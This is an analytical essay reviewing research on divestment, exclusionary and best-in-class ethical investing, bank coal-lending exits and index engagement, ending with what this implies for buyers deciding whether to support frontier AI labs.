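The market premium is the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets. D is the dirty companies' share of the market's value, x is the fraction of wealth whose owners exclude them, and ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. In slides from 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen put numbers to each part:

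| Part of the calculation | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Market premium | 6% | Historical average |
| Dirty share of the market (D) | 27% | American companies in FTSE's general index but not in its ethical one, FTSE4Good |
| Excluding wealth relative to the rest | 2 / 98 = 2.04% | ESG funds held about 2% of mutual fund assets |
| Risk that clean shares can't replace | 1 − 0.93² = 13.5% | Correlation over the previous five years |
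| Result | 0.44 basis points | The four values multiplied together |

The effect is small mainly because of the values in the third and fourth rows. When 2% of investors sell their shares in dirty companies, the remaining investors have to buy only about two cents more of those shares for each dollar of them they already hold. And because large baskets of clean and dirty shares rise and fall almost together, an investor who swaps some of one for the other takes on little new risk and will do so for a slightly higher return. The cement maker's cost of capital would rise from 8% to 8.0044%, and it would still build the plant that it expects to earn 9%.

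The figure rises under other assumptions but stays small. Some industry groups claim that a third of investors have ethical preferences. If all of them excluded the whole dirty group, the gap would widen by 10.6 basis points. A narrower definition counts as dirty only the companies that no socially conscious fund holds. These companies make up 18% of the market and have a lower correlation with the rest, 0.8, but if investors with 2% of wealth excluded them, the effect would still be only 0.79 basis points.

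Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Their approximate formula gives a gap in the cost of capital of one percentage point when 82% of investors exclude. When a quarter exclude, it gives about 0.07 percentage points, whereas the worked example of Heinkel and colleagues' model gave almost 1.5. In the older example, polluters are a much more distinct kind of investment, so the remaining investors want far more compensation for holding extra shares in them.

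Berk and van Binsbergen also tested the prediction on companies that joined or left FTSE's ethical indices for the American market between 2002 and 2021, including the index that the Vanguard FTSE Social Index Fund follows. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The returns of members and non-members also barely differed, although that estimate was imprecise.

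This result is as much a problem for best-in-class screening as for exclusion, because entry to such an index is one of the rewards a company gets for improving its record. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.24% gain is $24 million, so a reform that cost shareholders more than that would not pay for itself through the share price. But the test concerns the small amount of money that followed these indices. The Vanguard fund, the largest of its kind, held $12 billion in 2021 in a market worth $50 trillion, so we can't infer from its purchases what would happen if a large part of the market moved.

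### Why the estimates are so far apart

Hong and Kacperczyk's estimate of 2% a year is about 450 times Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points. Some of the difference comes from how much money is invested with exclusions. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that about 12% of professionally managed American assets were under some kind of social screen in 2001. But if that share is 12% instead of 2%, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula still gives only about three basis points.

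The larger disagreement is about the investors who don't exclude. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, these investors are diversified and will buy more of the dirty shares for a slightly higher expected return. Hong and Kacperczyk draw on a model by Robert Merton in which some shares have few owners. Those owners can't spread the risk of a lawsuit or a failed product across the whole market, so they want a higher return for bearing it. On this view, willing buyers are limited even when the shares are cheap, which fits the finding that sin companies stayed cheap for forty years although mutual funds and hedge funds were free to buy them.

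Research on investor demand supports the idea that buyers are slow to respond. In *A Demand System Approach to Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Yogo (2019) estimated demand from the shares that institutions held and found it much less sensitive to price than standard models assume. Suppose excluding investors own 2% of the company that pays $8 a share, and the price has to fall by 1% for every 1% of the shares that others take over. The price then drops from $100 to $98, and the cost of capital rises by 16 basis points, from 8% to 8.16%. This increase is many times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure but still too small to stop the cement maker's plant.

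Other investors do take over the shares. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2023), in *Green Tilts*, found that the largest American institutions have moved increasingly towards companies with good environmental records, while smaller institutions and households have moved the other way. Most investors who sold "brown" shares sold only some of them. We can't tell from households' purchases how large a discount they required.

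In *Climate Capitalists*, Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2023) used the cost of capital that managers reported rather than share prices. They found that since 2016 greener companies have put theirs about one percentage point below that of browner ones. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, exclusion would produce a gap that large only if more than four-fifths of investors took part. Managers may be overestimating the effect of ethical investing, but a company that uses a higher figure to judge new projects will turn some of them down whether or not the figure is right. The gap may also have other causes, such as managers expecting stricter climate rules. And managers' figures usually combine the cost of shares with the cost of loans, while Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation covers only shares.

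These results can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of exclusion. The effect on the cost of share capital is small under either view of demand when a small minority avoids a quarter of the stock market, but it may reach one or two percentage points when large institutions avoid a few dozen companies for decades.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing new money would work any better. They argue that plenty of other investors will fund any profitable project, so an ethical investor should instead pay for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money, or buy shares and use the votes. Coal is the best test of whether other investors will step in, because mines and power stations need a lot of capital, much of it from banks, and since 2015 many banks have announced that they will stop providing it.

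Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, found that banks' refusals to finance coal companies had large effects. Their January 2024 draft covers 486 coal companies, which produce about three-quarters of the world's coal, and the policies of 82 banks that had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt.

Banks' coal policies vary widely. From 2020, the Japanese bank MUFG stopped financing new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops, but ruled out little else. Barclays stopped financing new and expanded coal projects in 2019. In 2020 it began to phase out general lending to companies that earn more than half their revenue from coal, and that limit is due to fall to 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee listed possible deals and scored each bank by the fraction it would refuse. At their strictest, MUFG's policy scores 0.14 and Barclays' scores 0.93.

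They then calculated each coal company's exposure from the banks that had financed it between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. If a company got 70% of its finance from Barclays and 30% from MUFG, its exposure at those maximum scores would be 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.69. A company with the opposite mix would have an exposure of 0.38. Because companies tend to stay with their banks, the first company would have more trouble borrowing for reasons that have little to do with its own plans.

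To test whether coal companies had simply wanted fewer loans, Green and Vallee compared banks that dealt with the same company in the same year, and found that the company borrowed less from those with strict policies. They also compared companies of similar size in the same country, which removes most of the influence of national regulation and local energy prices. The banks that adopted strict policies were not those whose coal business was already shrinking. However, five banks account for 88% of the weight in the estimate.

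A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, borrowed about 20% less each year. The effect was larger for small companies and for those that worked almost entirely in coal. Long-term debt and total assets also fell.

Green and Vallee found little replacement funding for exposed companies, which didn't form new relationships with banks that still financed coal or issue more shares. Some of their existing lenders may have taken a larger part of each loan, but the data are too rough to tell. In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, described its banking relationships as strong. Three years later, the same executive said it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

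Power stations also closed earlier. After 2015, a station was 41% more likely to retire in a given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. If 20 in every 1,000 stations would otherwise have closed that year, about 28 would close. Exposure didn't predict closures before 2015, as one would expect if the policies caused the later closures. Stations that stayed open also emitted less, probably because they ran for fewer hours.

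The drop in borrowing doesn't fully match the closures, because it appeared mainly among mining companies, whereas the closures concern power stations. Green and Vallee suggest that electricity companies could still borrow for other purposes, including replacing coal, since most bank policies allowed it. If so, the banks' refusals changed what those companies built more than how much they could borrow.

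In the draft, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies cut emissions by about one gigaton (a billion tonnes) of CO2 equivalent, but they didn't subtract the emissions of any power stations that replaced the closed ones. The published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatons, roughly the lifetime emissions of 12 million petrol cars at about 50 tonnes each. World coal production was still growing when they wrote, so the policies slowed the industry in some places but didn't shrink it overall.

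### Refusals that changed little

Other lending restrictions have achieved much less. Several American banks had earlier promised to limit loans to companies that mine coal by blasting the tops off mountains. The banks introduced these limits at different dates. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* compares lending before and after each bank's change, and finds no meaningful difference in average lending or in the mining itself. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks in the affected states were more likely to cut such loans. Most of the banks hadn't really withdrawn, so replacement lenders can't be the main reason the limits failed.

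Banks did withdraw under Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme that pressed them to drop certain kinds of customer, such as payday lenders. According to Green and Vallee, Sachdeva and colleagues found that the affected businesses fully replaced their lost loans. Only a small group of banks was involved, so the businesses could turn to many others.

Brazil had a similar problem in 2017, when it required large banks to consider social and environmental risks in deciding how much capital they needed. The large banks cut lending to exposed industries, especially long-term loans to small companies. But Miguel and colleagues (2024) found that smaller banks, which the rule exempted, then lent more to the same industries.

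Broad climate promises have a mixed record. Kacperczyk and Peydró studied large loans made by groups of banks around the world. They compared lenders that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, which asks companies to set emissions goals in line with climate science, with lenders that had not. Companies with high emissions got less credit from the committed banks. According to Green and Vallee's summary, however, part of the shift consisted of new loans to greener companies, and the polluters' emissions didn't fall. Sastry and colleagues found that banks with general climate commitments withdrew from polluting industries no more than other banks did.

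Green and Vallee checked whether such general commitments might explain their findings, but the effect of the specific coal policies hardly changed when they controlled for a coal company's ties to banks in the initiative. A ban on loans for new coal power stations is easy to apply and check, whereas a bank that promises to align its whole loan book with a temperature target can still lend to almost anyone this year.

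### New money, few substitutes and enough participants

| Refusal | Who took part | Replacement money | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of companies in South Africa | Some American institutions | Other shareholders | Little discernible effect on prices |
| Tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares | Many pension funds, universities, banks and insurers | Other shareholders, at a discount, and more debt | Valuations 15% to 20% lower |
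| Shares outside an ethical index | About 2% of investors' wealth | Other shareholders | About 0.44 basis points |
| Loans to coal companies | Banks that had supplied 60% of the industry's debt | Little | Less borrowing and earlier plant closures |
| Loans to Operation Choke Point's targets | A small group of banks | Other banks | Full replacement of lost loans |
| Loans for mountaintop mining | Several banks, many of which kept lending | Little needed | No meaningful change |

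The coal policies, which withheld new financing, had the clearest effect on what companies did. A coal company that loses a loan has to find the cash elsewhere or do without the project. A 15% fall in a tobacco company's share price affects its funding only when it next needs to sell shares, which may never happen if it pays for everything out of profits. Refusing a loan would likewise have little effect on a company that never borrows.

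Withholding new money isn't enough if someone else will supply it, as Operation Choke Point showed. Coal companies were unusually vulnerable because a new bank has to learn a great deal about a mine or power station before lending against it for decades. They also couldn't easily find other owners with more money. Green and Vallee cite a finding that private, institutional and foreign owners held only 11% of America's coal-fired capacity. An AI lab that lost a customer would be in a similar position only if other customers were as hard to find as other banks were for coal companies.

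The number of lenders that refuse matters because each refusal leaves fewer substitutes. In their draft, Green and Vallee estimated that existing coal policies would prevent 15 gigatons of emissions by 2050. The figure would be 54 gigatons if every coal plant were as exposed to the policies as the average affected plant is. Coal power would have to cut 126 gigatons to keep warming below 2°C. Reaching the larger estimate would require the lenders that now profit from other banks' absence to stop financing coal too.

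Banks restricted coal lending without a single shared agreement. Each wrote its own coal policy, most after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, and customers who lost one lender found that others were leaving too. The alliances that encouraged such policies have since weakened. In late 2024 and early 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group committed to cutting the emissions its members finance (Peyton, 2025, *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector*). Leaving didn't automatically cancel a bank's own coal policy. But Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, when such policies were still spreading. If large lenders return to coal, the banks that keep refusing will have much less effect.

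## How polluting companies behave when money becomes dearer

When banks stopped lending to coal companies, some power stations closed early. But most polluters under financial pressure stay open and have to cut something. If they cut spending on cleaner equipment first, exclusion could make each company dirtier even as it shrinks the industry.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, estimate impact elasticity, the change in a company's harm that follows a change in its cost of capital. In their data, polluting companies get dirtier when capital becomes more expensive, while companies that were already clean barely change. An investor who shifts money from polluting companies to clean ones may therefore make the polluters worse while barely improving the clean companies.

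### An insurer and a cement maker

Their example compares Travelers, an American insurer, with Martin Marietta, which supplies cement and other heavy building materials. In 2021 Travelers emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon, about 1 tonne per $1 million of revenue. Martin Marietta emitted about 5.1 million tonnes, or roughly 1,000 tonnes per $1 million. A typical sustainable fund would buy the insurer and avoid the cement maker.

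But Travelers has little left to cut. It has already halved its emissions with better light bulbs, insulation and electric vehicles. If it eliminated the rest, the saving would equal a cut of about 0.7% at Martin Marietta. (Hartzmark and Shue give 0.1%, because they compare the two companies per dollar of revenue.)

Martin Marietta can raise or lower its emissions far more than Travelers can. Between 2016 and 2019 it spent money on cleaner production and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 tons to 0.77. If a struggle to survive led it to reverse those gains, its emissions would rise by about a million tonnes a year, 30 times what Travelers emits.

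### Why a higher cost of capital favours the dirtier project

The explanation rests on a standard formula for what a project is worth. If a project pays C next year and the payment then grows at a rate g every year,

value = C / (r − g)

where r is the cost of capital. Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kiln going, which brings in $10 million a year, or build a cleaner one. The clean kiln brings in only $5 million next year, but that income grows by 5% a year.

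| Cost of capital | Value of the old kiln | Value of the clean kiln |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $125.0m | $166.7m |
| 10% | $100.0m | $100.0m |
| 12% | $83.3m | $71.4m |

The clean kiln first earns more than the old one in the sixteenth year, and a higher cost of capital reduces the value of distant income the most. At a 10% cost of capital, the two kilns are equally good investments. The old one is better at 12%, and the clean one is better at 8%.

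Wind power is also sensitive to interest rates because nearly all the cost comes at the start. In late 2023 Ørsted, a Danish wind developer that used to be an oil and gas company, cancelled two large projects in New Jersey and wrote down $4 billion. The head of its American operations blamed rising interest rates.

A company close to bankruptcy has another reason to put off a new kiln, because much of the benefit would go to its lenders. Hartzmark and Shue (October 2024 draft) cite two studies of companies that put the short term first. Thomas and colleagues found that companies cut back on pollution control to meet earnings targets. Gilje and colleagues found that oil and gas companies in distress brought forward drilling in existing wells, which reduced the projects' long-run earnings.

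The argument assumes that the cost of capital rises equally for everything the company does. If investors charged 12% for the old kiln but still 10% for the clean one, the values would be $83.3 million and $100 million, and the manager would build the clean one. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) offers some evidence that such distinctions matter. Using American census data, Bellon found that companies polluted more, and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, when their lenders faced less legal liability for environmental damage. Lenders who faced more liability offered worse terms. In that case, companies with more expensive loans polluted less because their lenders had a reason to care what they did.

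### The evidence from 2002 to 2020

Hartzmark and Shue measured the emissions intensity of American listed companies, which is emissions divided by revenue. Their data, from the data firm Trucost, cover each company's own emissions and those from the electricity, steam and heating it buys. Each year they sorted the companies into five equal groups by the previous year's intensity, and they call the highest fifth brown and the lowest fifth green.

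Brown companies emitted an average of 1,309 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, 257 times the green companies' average of 5.1. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, reports that ratio from the newest version of Hartzmark and Shue's paper. In a December 2023 draft, Hartzmark and Shue (2023) gave the ratio as 261 and found that brown companies' emissions intensity varied about 150 times as much from year to year as green companies' did. The 2024 draft raised the figure for yearly variation to 164. These revisions don't affect the argument, because a 1% cut at the average brown company still removes more than twice what a green company of the same size emits in total.

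Ethical investors have not caused enough large, separate changes in the cost of capital for a good statistical test. Hartzmark and Shue therefore studied other events that raise or lower firms' cost of capital, and measured how the firms' emissions intensity changed over the following year.

| Event | Brown companies (tonnes per $1m) | Green companies (tonnes per $1m) |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own shares return 10% | −8 | About 0 |
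| Other shares in its industry return 10% | −13 | −1 |
| Its profits fall very low relative to its interest bill | +41 | −5 |
| Its estimated cost of capital rises by one percentage point | +6 | No clear change |

The second row uses the share prices of a company's whole industry because the company's own shares might rise if investors expect it to clean up, but its plans are unlikely to move the shares of the whole industry. Using three other signs of distress instead of low profits gave increases of 45 to 74 tonnes at brown companies.

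A good year for an industry also brings in more cash and improves its prospects, so the first three rows don't isolate the cost of capital. The fourth row comes closer by using the rate of return at which a company's forecast profits would justify its share price. The precise estimate is 6.2 tonnes for each percentage point. According to Powell, the 2026 version gets 4 to 5 tonnes when it uses the cost of debt, or the average cost of debt and shares combined.

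Other tests use changes in the cost of capital that have little to do with a company's plans. In some years investors want dividends more, and they pay more for shares in companies with high dividends. In those years, brown companies with high dividends cut their intensity by 43 tonnes more than other brown companies, or 2.6% of their usual level. Hartzmark and Shue also found that the same industry downturn raised intensity more at brown companies with heavy debts. The 2026 version adds a test based on how much of a company's long-term debt happened to fall due during the credit crisis that began in 2007.

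These results all have the same direction, so polluters short of money probably do emit more per dollar of sales. The size of the effect is less certain. Over five years, the estimates imply that a 10% return in an industry's shares lowers its green companies' intensity by about 5 tonnes, which is everything they emit. Cheaper capital is very unlikely to have caused a drop that large, so the long-run figures probably include some wider trend.

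Dividing emissions by revenue also makes the measure sensitive to prices. If the price of cement falls, a company that makes the same cement in the same kilns has higher emissions per dollar of revenue, and its shares will probably fall too. Hartzmark and Shue consider the similar case of an airline that flies emptier planes after a shock until it can drop some routes. They reject this kind of explanation because the effect on brown companies grows over five years instead of fading. But a lasting fall in prices could also produce a lasting rise in emissions per dollar. The dividend test is less open to this objection, since a change in investors' taste for dividends shouldn't alter the price of cement.

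The most important limit is that most of these events had nothing to do with ethical investing. A company that has to refinance its debt in a credit crisis can't get better terms by cleaning up, whereas a company that ethical investors avoid might win those investors back by doing so. Hartzmark and Shue accept that this reward for cleaning up could outweigh the effect they measured, but they found that sustainable funds rarely offered it to brown companies.

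### Emissions per dollar and total emissions

A company can become dirtier per dollar of sales and still emit less in total if its sales fall far enough. Hartzmark and Shue consider it obvious that a large enough rise in the cost of capital will shrink an industry and eventually close it, and they accept that exclusion is not counterproductive for an investor who wants that outcome. They also narrowed their main claim over time. In their 2023 draft, they wrote that moving money from brown companies to green ones "may be counterproductive". By 2024 they claimed only that the strategy has a counterproductive channel and that its net effect depends on other forces.

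The increase in intensity is small enough for those other forces to matter. For the average brown company, 6.2 tonnes is less than half of 1% of its emissions intensity. If a one-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital reduced the company's output by more than that, its total emissions would fall.

The 2026 version estimates the net result for two imaginary companies with sales of $35 billion each. According to Powell, one has the emissions of an average brown company and the other those of an average green one, and ethical investors open a gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital. If the companies are in different industries, Hartzmark and Shue assume that output responds only weakly, because builders can't use insurance or software instead of cement. Total emissions then rise by 83,720 tonnes. An increase in intensity of 5 tonnes and a change in output of 0.2% reproduce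 that figure:

| Change | Tonnes of emissions |
|---|---|
| Brown company emits 5 tonnes more per $1m of sales | +175,000 |
| Brown company sells 0.2% less | −91,630 |
| Green company sells 0.2% more | +350 |
| Total | +83,720 |

If the companies compete in the same industry, customers switch more readily to the cleaner one, and total emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Hartzmark and Shue conclude that favouring the cleaner companies within an industry is more likely to cut global emissions than abandoning the industry. This is their strongest support for best-in-class screening.

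This support is weak, however. The brown company emits 45.8 million tonnes a year, so the two results amount to a rise of 0.18% and a fall of 0.04%. If output in the first case had changed by 0.4% instead of 0.2%, total emissions would have fallen there too. In the second case, the brown company has a rival that is 257 times cleaner, which few cement makers have. And if exclusion raises the cost of capital by less than a basis point, as Berk and van Binsbergen calculate, neither strategy would have a noticeable effect this way.

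Companies can also use cheaper capital to pollute more. *Drivers of Firm Investment in Low and High-Carbon Energy* (2023) follows listed electricity companies from 2012 to 2021 and finds that a lower cost of debt led them to invest more in both clean and dirty power. An investor who hopes cheap capital will clean up a polluter needs the clean investment to replace the dirty investment, not just add to it.

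The result can be very different when lenders refuse money altogether, as with coal. Green and Vallee found about eight more early closures a year for every 1,000 power stations. Within a year or so, those closures would outweigh a half-percent rise in emissions per unit of output at the stations that stayed open.

### What happened after funds sold polluters

In *The effects of mutual fund decarbonization on stock prices and carbon emissions*, Rohleder, Wilkens and Zink studied companies whose shares investors had sold because of carbon. They examined 4,646 American and European share funds from 2010 to 2017, identified those cutting the carbon intensity of their portfolios fastest, and then identified the companies whose shares those funds sold most heavily.

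Over two years, these companies' shares fell by 6.7% relative to their industries. Over four years, their total emissions fell by 2.3%. Over the same four years, emissions rose by 8.0% at companies that funds were not selling heavily and by 6.4% at companies that funds sold for reasons unrelated to carbon. Excluding cases in which shareholders were also filing climate resolutions made almost no difference.

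This doesn't necessarily contradict Hartzmark and Shue, because a company can cut its total emissions while its emissions per dollar rise. Deliberate divestment also gives managers an incentive that a credit crisis doesn't, since they may hope to win the funds back by cutting emissions.

The evidence that the selling caused the cuts is not strong. Data firms had estimated 55% of the emissions figures, and companies had reported only 39%. When Rohleder and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes over time, the effects over two and three years were statistically significant, but the four-year effect no longer was.

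Their regressions also include companies that these funds sold less heavily, and those results are less favourable. Without those extra controls, companies whose share price held up after the selling increased their emissions over four years by about 18 percentage points more than companies the funds weren't selling. For companies whose price fell, the difference was about 7 points. A falling share price therefore went with slower growth in emissions, but emissions at these companies still grew faster than at companies the funds weren't selling.

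A company can also lower its emissions by selling a polluting plant. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 1,105 American plants sold between 2000 and 2020. Toxic pollution at those plants did not fall after the sale, though the sellers' environmental ratings improved. Rohleder and colleagues measured the emissions of companies, not plants, so such sales could account for some of the reductions they found.

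### Green patents at oil companies

Edmans and colleagues cite evidence on energy companies' green patents from *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect* (Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen, 2020) in favour of tilting. The paper's early draft covered patents from 2008 to 2017. In an article on that draft, Senz lists five oil companies among the 50 largest producers of green patents: ExxonMobil (11th), Shell (18th), BP (27th), ConocoPhillips (28th) and Chevron (30th).

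The published version of *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect* reports that the energy companies' green patents were also of higher quality, which matters because a large company can file many patents of little value. These companies seem to have moved early in many technologies and produced work that alternative energy companies later built on. They also hired people and invested capital alongside the patents. Even so, they received lower ESG scores and less money from funds, and further green innovation didn't improve their treatment.

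Oil companies did this research while many ethical funds were already avoiding them, which weakens the argument that excluding them deprives useful research of funding. Cohen and colleagues think the likely motive is competition, because an oil company that expects its present technology to become obsolete wants to own the replacement. If so, the research may not depend much on ethical investors. The companies also may not use what they have patented, and a new technology may add to their oil sales instead of replacing them.

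Frontier labs likewise produce safety research that other people can use, and an organisation that refuses to buy from them withdraws some of the revenue that helps fund it. The effect may be small if the labs have their own reasons to continue the research. A lab can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions, for example, so it will fund some research on control without encouragement from ethical buyers. It has less commercial reason to fund research that mainly protects people outside the lab.

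### Whether a squeezed lab would cut its safety work

No study comparable to Hartzmark and Shue's isolates the effect of a lab's finances on its safety work. Such a study would be hard to do because there are only a few frontier labs and no agreed unit for the danger their models create. Hartzmark and Shue had about 24,000 yearly observations of companies and a common unit of harm, the tonne.

Their explanation can still help predict which safety work would suffer. Some safety work helps bring in revenue quickly. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping criminals also reassures business customers, so a lab that needs revenue has a reason to keep it. Testing a finished model delays its release only briefly. If a model will be worth $1 billion on release, waiting two months costs about $16 million when the cost of capital is 10%, and $19 million when it is 12%. The extra $3 million is unlikely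 to decide whether the lab runs the tests.

Long-term research is more exposed to a rise in the cost of capital. Suppose a project on controlling far more capable models would be worth $100 million to the lab in ten years. Its value today is $38.6 million at a cost of capital of 10% but only $32.2 million at 12%, a fall of about a sixth. If labs respond as cement makers do, they would cut this kind of safety work first when capital becomes more expensive. A lab that was running out of cash might also cut testing, since that would save the testers' salaries at once.

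A lab with plenty of money may still rush a model out because a rival is about to release one, so shortened tests or the loss of safety staff would not show that a lab was short of money. The cause matters to a buyer because more revenue could help a lab that can't afford careful testing, but for a lab racing a rival it may just increase the reward for releasing first.

The analogy with cement also has a more basic weakness. A cement maker's dirty option is to keep using its old kiln, which is cheap and pays immediately, while the clean option needs a large investment. At a frontier lab, the most dangerous project may be the one that needs the large investment. Suppose the lab can either keep selling its present model for $10 million a year or train a much more capable one that brings in $5 million next year, growing by 5% a year. These are the same figures as for the two kilns, so at a 12%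 cost of capital, keeping the old model is worth more. A buyer who thinks the main danger lies in more capable models would welcome that result. For this buyer, Hartzmark and Shue's formula supports raising the lab's cost of capital.

### Care with each model and the pace of development

The choice therefore depends partly on what makes AI dangerous. If the risk comes mainly from carelessness with individual models, such as weak filters or skipped tests, it resembles emissions per dollar. Financial pressure could make that risk worse, and the finding about brown companies is a reason to keep paying. But if the risk comes mainly from how fast the whole industry builds more capable systems, it resembles total emissions, and a lab that trains fewer models may do less harm even if it takes less care with each one.

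A buyer might worry about both how risky each model is and how many a lab trains. Suppose a loss of revenue makes a lab less careful, so that each large model it trains carries 5% more risk. If the lab also trains 10% fewer such models, its total risk falls by 5.5%. If it trains only 3% fewer, its total risk rises by about 2%. This assumes that the risks of separate models add up and that no rival trains the models the lab gives up. If a rival does, the buyer has slowed one lab without slowing the industry, and it matters more how careful the leading lab is.

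Even a buyer who cares mainly about carelessness can't conclude that the money should go to the safest lab. Under the impact elasticity argument, it should go to companies that still have a lot of harm to remove and would remove more of it if capital were cheaper. Travelers, an insurer, doesn't meet the first condition. The safest frontier lab probably does, because it is still training some of the most capable models in the world, which makes it more like a well-run cement maker than an insurer. But it may not meet the second condition if investors already give it all the money it can use. The buyer would then have to look for a lab whose safety work is short of money.

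## How companies respond when investors reward the leaders

An AI lab that doesn't need more capital might still improve its conduct to protect its reputation. Companies have improved their conduct to keep their place in FTSE4Good, an ethical share index that removes members that fall short of its published standards. They improved when FTSE told them what to fix and by when. Funds that simply buy shares in well-behaved companies have had no comparable effect.

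### Three years to comply or leave

At first FTSE4Good set environmental standards only for companies in high-risk industries. In 2002 FTSE made the standards stricter and extended them to all companies. Oil and chemical companies needed an environmental policy, a system for carrying it out and a published report. Banks and electronics makers needed the policy and the system, while software companies needed only a policy statement. Members that fell short had until 2005 to comply, or FTSE would remove them.

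*Change for Good* (Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova, 2011) compared 388 of those members with 658 large companies that also fell short but were outside the index. FTSE wrote to the members repeatedly to explain the new standards and remind them of the deadline, but did not contact the other companies.

| | Members facing removal | Companies outside the index |
|---|---|---|
| Fell short in 2002 | 388 | 658 |
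| Contact from FTSE | Repeated | None |
| In high-risk industries | 5% | 49% |
| Met the standards in 2005 | 191 (49%) | 154 (23%) |

If the members had complied only as often as the outsiders, about 100 fewer of them would have met the standards.

The raw gap could mislead, because nearly half the outsiders were in high-risk industries, where companies had to do far more to comply. Every member had also met FTSE's separate standards on stakeholder relations, while about a third of the outsiders had. Mackenzie and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and for how common compliance already was in each company's industry and country. The members' odds of complying were still about 2.8 to 4 times as high as the outsiders'. In a group where 23% would have complied anyway, those odds correspond to a compliance rate of roughly 46% to 55%.

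These adjustments can't account for every difference between companies. A company that cared about its reputation may have been more likely both to be in the index and to act on a letter from FTSE. But the effect was stronger in industries and countries where membership was common, which suggests that companies didn't want to drop out while their competitors stayed in.

A company could also meet these standards without polluting any less, because they covered policies, management systems and reports. Rodionova's later thesis, *Engaging on corporate social responsibility*, found that the effect on environmental management lasted at least five years. FTSE later added climate standards, and Rodionova found some evidence that companies that met them then cut their greenhouse gas emissions.

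### Rules against bribery

In July 2006, FTSE announced rules against bribery that used the same method. They applied to companies whose industry, countries of operation and dealings with governments all exposed them to corruption. These companies had to ban bribes, train their staff, give employees a safe way to report concerns and publish their policy.

Slager and Chapple's *Carrot and Stick?* followed 254 of these companies in Europe from 2007 to 2010, using FTSE's files and more than 500 emails. A company that FTSE had threatened with removal had 2.9 times the odds of meeting the index's standards a year later. Across the whole sample, companies met the standards 57% of the time, and an odds ratio of 2.9 would raise that chance to about 79%.

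The ratio may overstate the threat's effect. Some companies in the comparison group, such as makers of weapons systems, could never have joined the index however good their bribery rules were. Compliance was also rising everywhere, and Britain was preparing a stricter bribery law. Slager and Chapple controlled for the year and whether a company was British, but not for whether it was eligible to join.

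Companies that advertised their membership, usually by printing the index's logo in their reports, had 5.7 times the odds of complying the next year. They had more to lose from a public removal, although they may also have taken the standards most seriously.

The researchers also measured how long each company spent in talks with FTSE and how much it did during them. Companies in talks of medium intensity, lasting about 7 to 15 months, later scored 1.2 points higher on a nine-point scale of anti-bribery practice. Shorter and longer talks had no clear effect. FTSE extended the deadline for companies that were making progress and promised in writing to comply, so the longest talks may have involved the hardest cases. Only about 2% of the observations, or roughly 16, involved medium-intensity talks, which is too few to establish an ideal length.

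### Bad marks without a deadline

Some companies have improved after a poor rating even without a deadline. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that an American agency had rated on their environmental records. The agency had expanded its coverage, so they could see how companies behaved once rated. According to Mackenzie and colleagues' summary, companies with poor ratings improved more than those with better ratings or none. They improved most where improvement was cheap or regulation was strict.

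Sharkey and Bromley compared companies that the same agency, KLD, added to its ratings between 2001 and 2004 with companies that it left unrated. According to Chicago Booth, they found that being rated prompted companies to respond regardless of their grade. On that evidence, a published safety scorecard might influence AI labs even if few customers used it to choose a supplier. But Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that most of the improvement would come from labs with poor scores rather than the top scorer.

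Gantchev, Giannetti and Li studied how the threat of selling affects companies after damaging news about their environmental or social conduct. They found that companies with more shareholders likely to sell over such news went on to improve. Managers could see from the news what had upset their investors, which they could not have learned from a gradual fall in the share price alone.

### Choosing good companies without improving them

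An ethical fund may own clean companies because it picked them or because it helped clean them up. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They used 18 measures of American companies' conduct from 2010 to 2019, including pollution, workplace injuries, employees' opinions of their employer and board diversity.

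Ethical funds picked cleaner companies. A company in which they owned an extra 0.66% of the shares, a typical difference between companies, emitted about half as much pollution per dollar of sales. But the funds didn't favour companies that were improving. Heath and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by how many steps they took to reduce pollution, and found that a company one fifth higher was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in an ethical fund. The likelihood fell by 1.1 points per fifth when they sorted companies by how much the number of steps had grown. Edmans and colleagues instead recommend buying companies because they have taken corrective action.

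Heath and colleagues wanted to find out whether the funds changed the companies they owned, so they needed a reason for ethical ownership to rise that was unrelated to the companies' conduct. They used the star ratings that Morningstar, an investment research firm, gives to funds. The stars depend only on past returns and risk, and the cutoffs are arbitrary. One fund may just earn four stars while another with almost the same record gets three, and investors then move money towards the first.

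The researchers matched ethical funds with ordinary funds that had similar size and past performance but one star fewer. The extra star left the ethical funds with about 23% more assets relative to the others. Funds usually spread new money across the shares they already hold, so the companies in these ethical funds gained ethical shareholders by chance.

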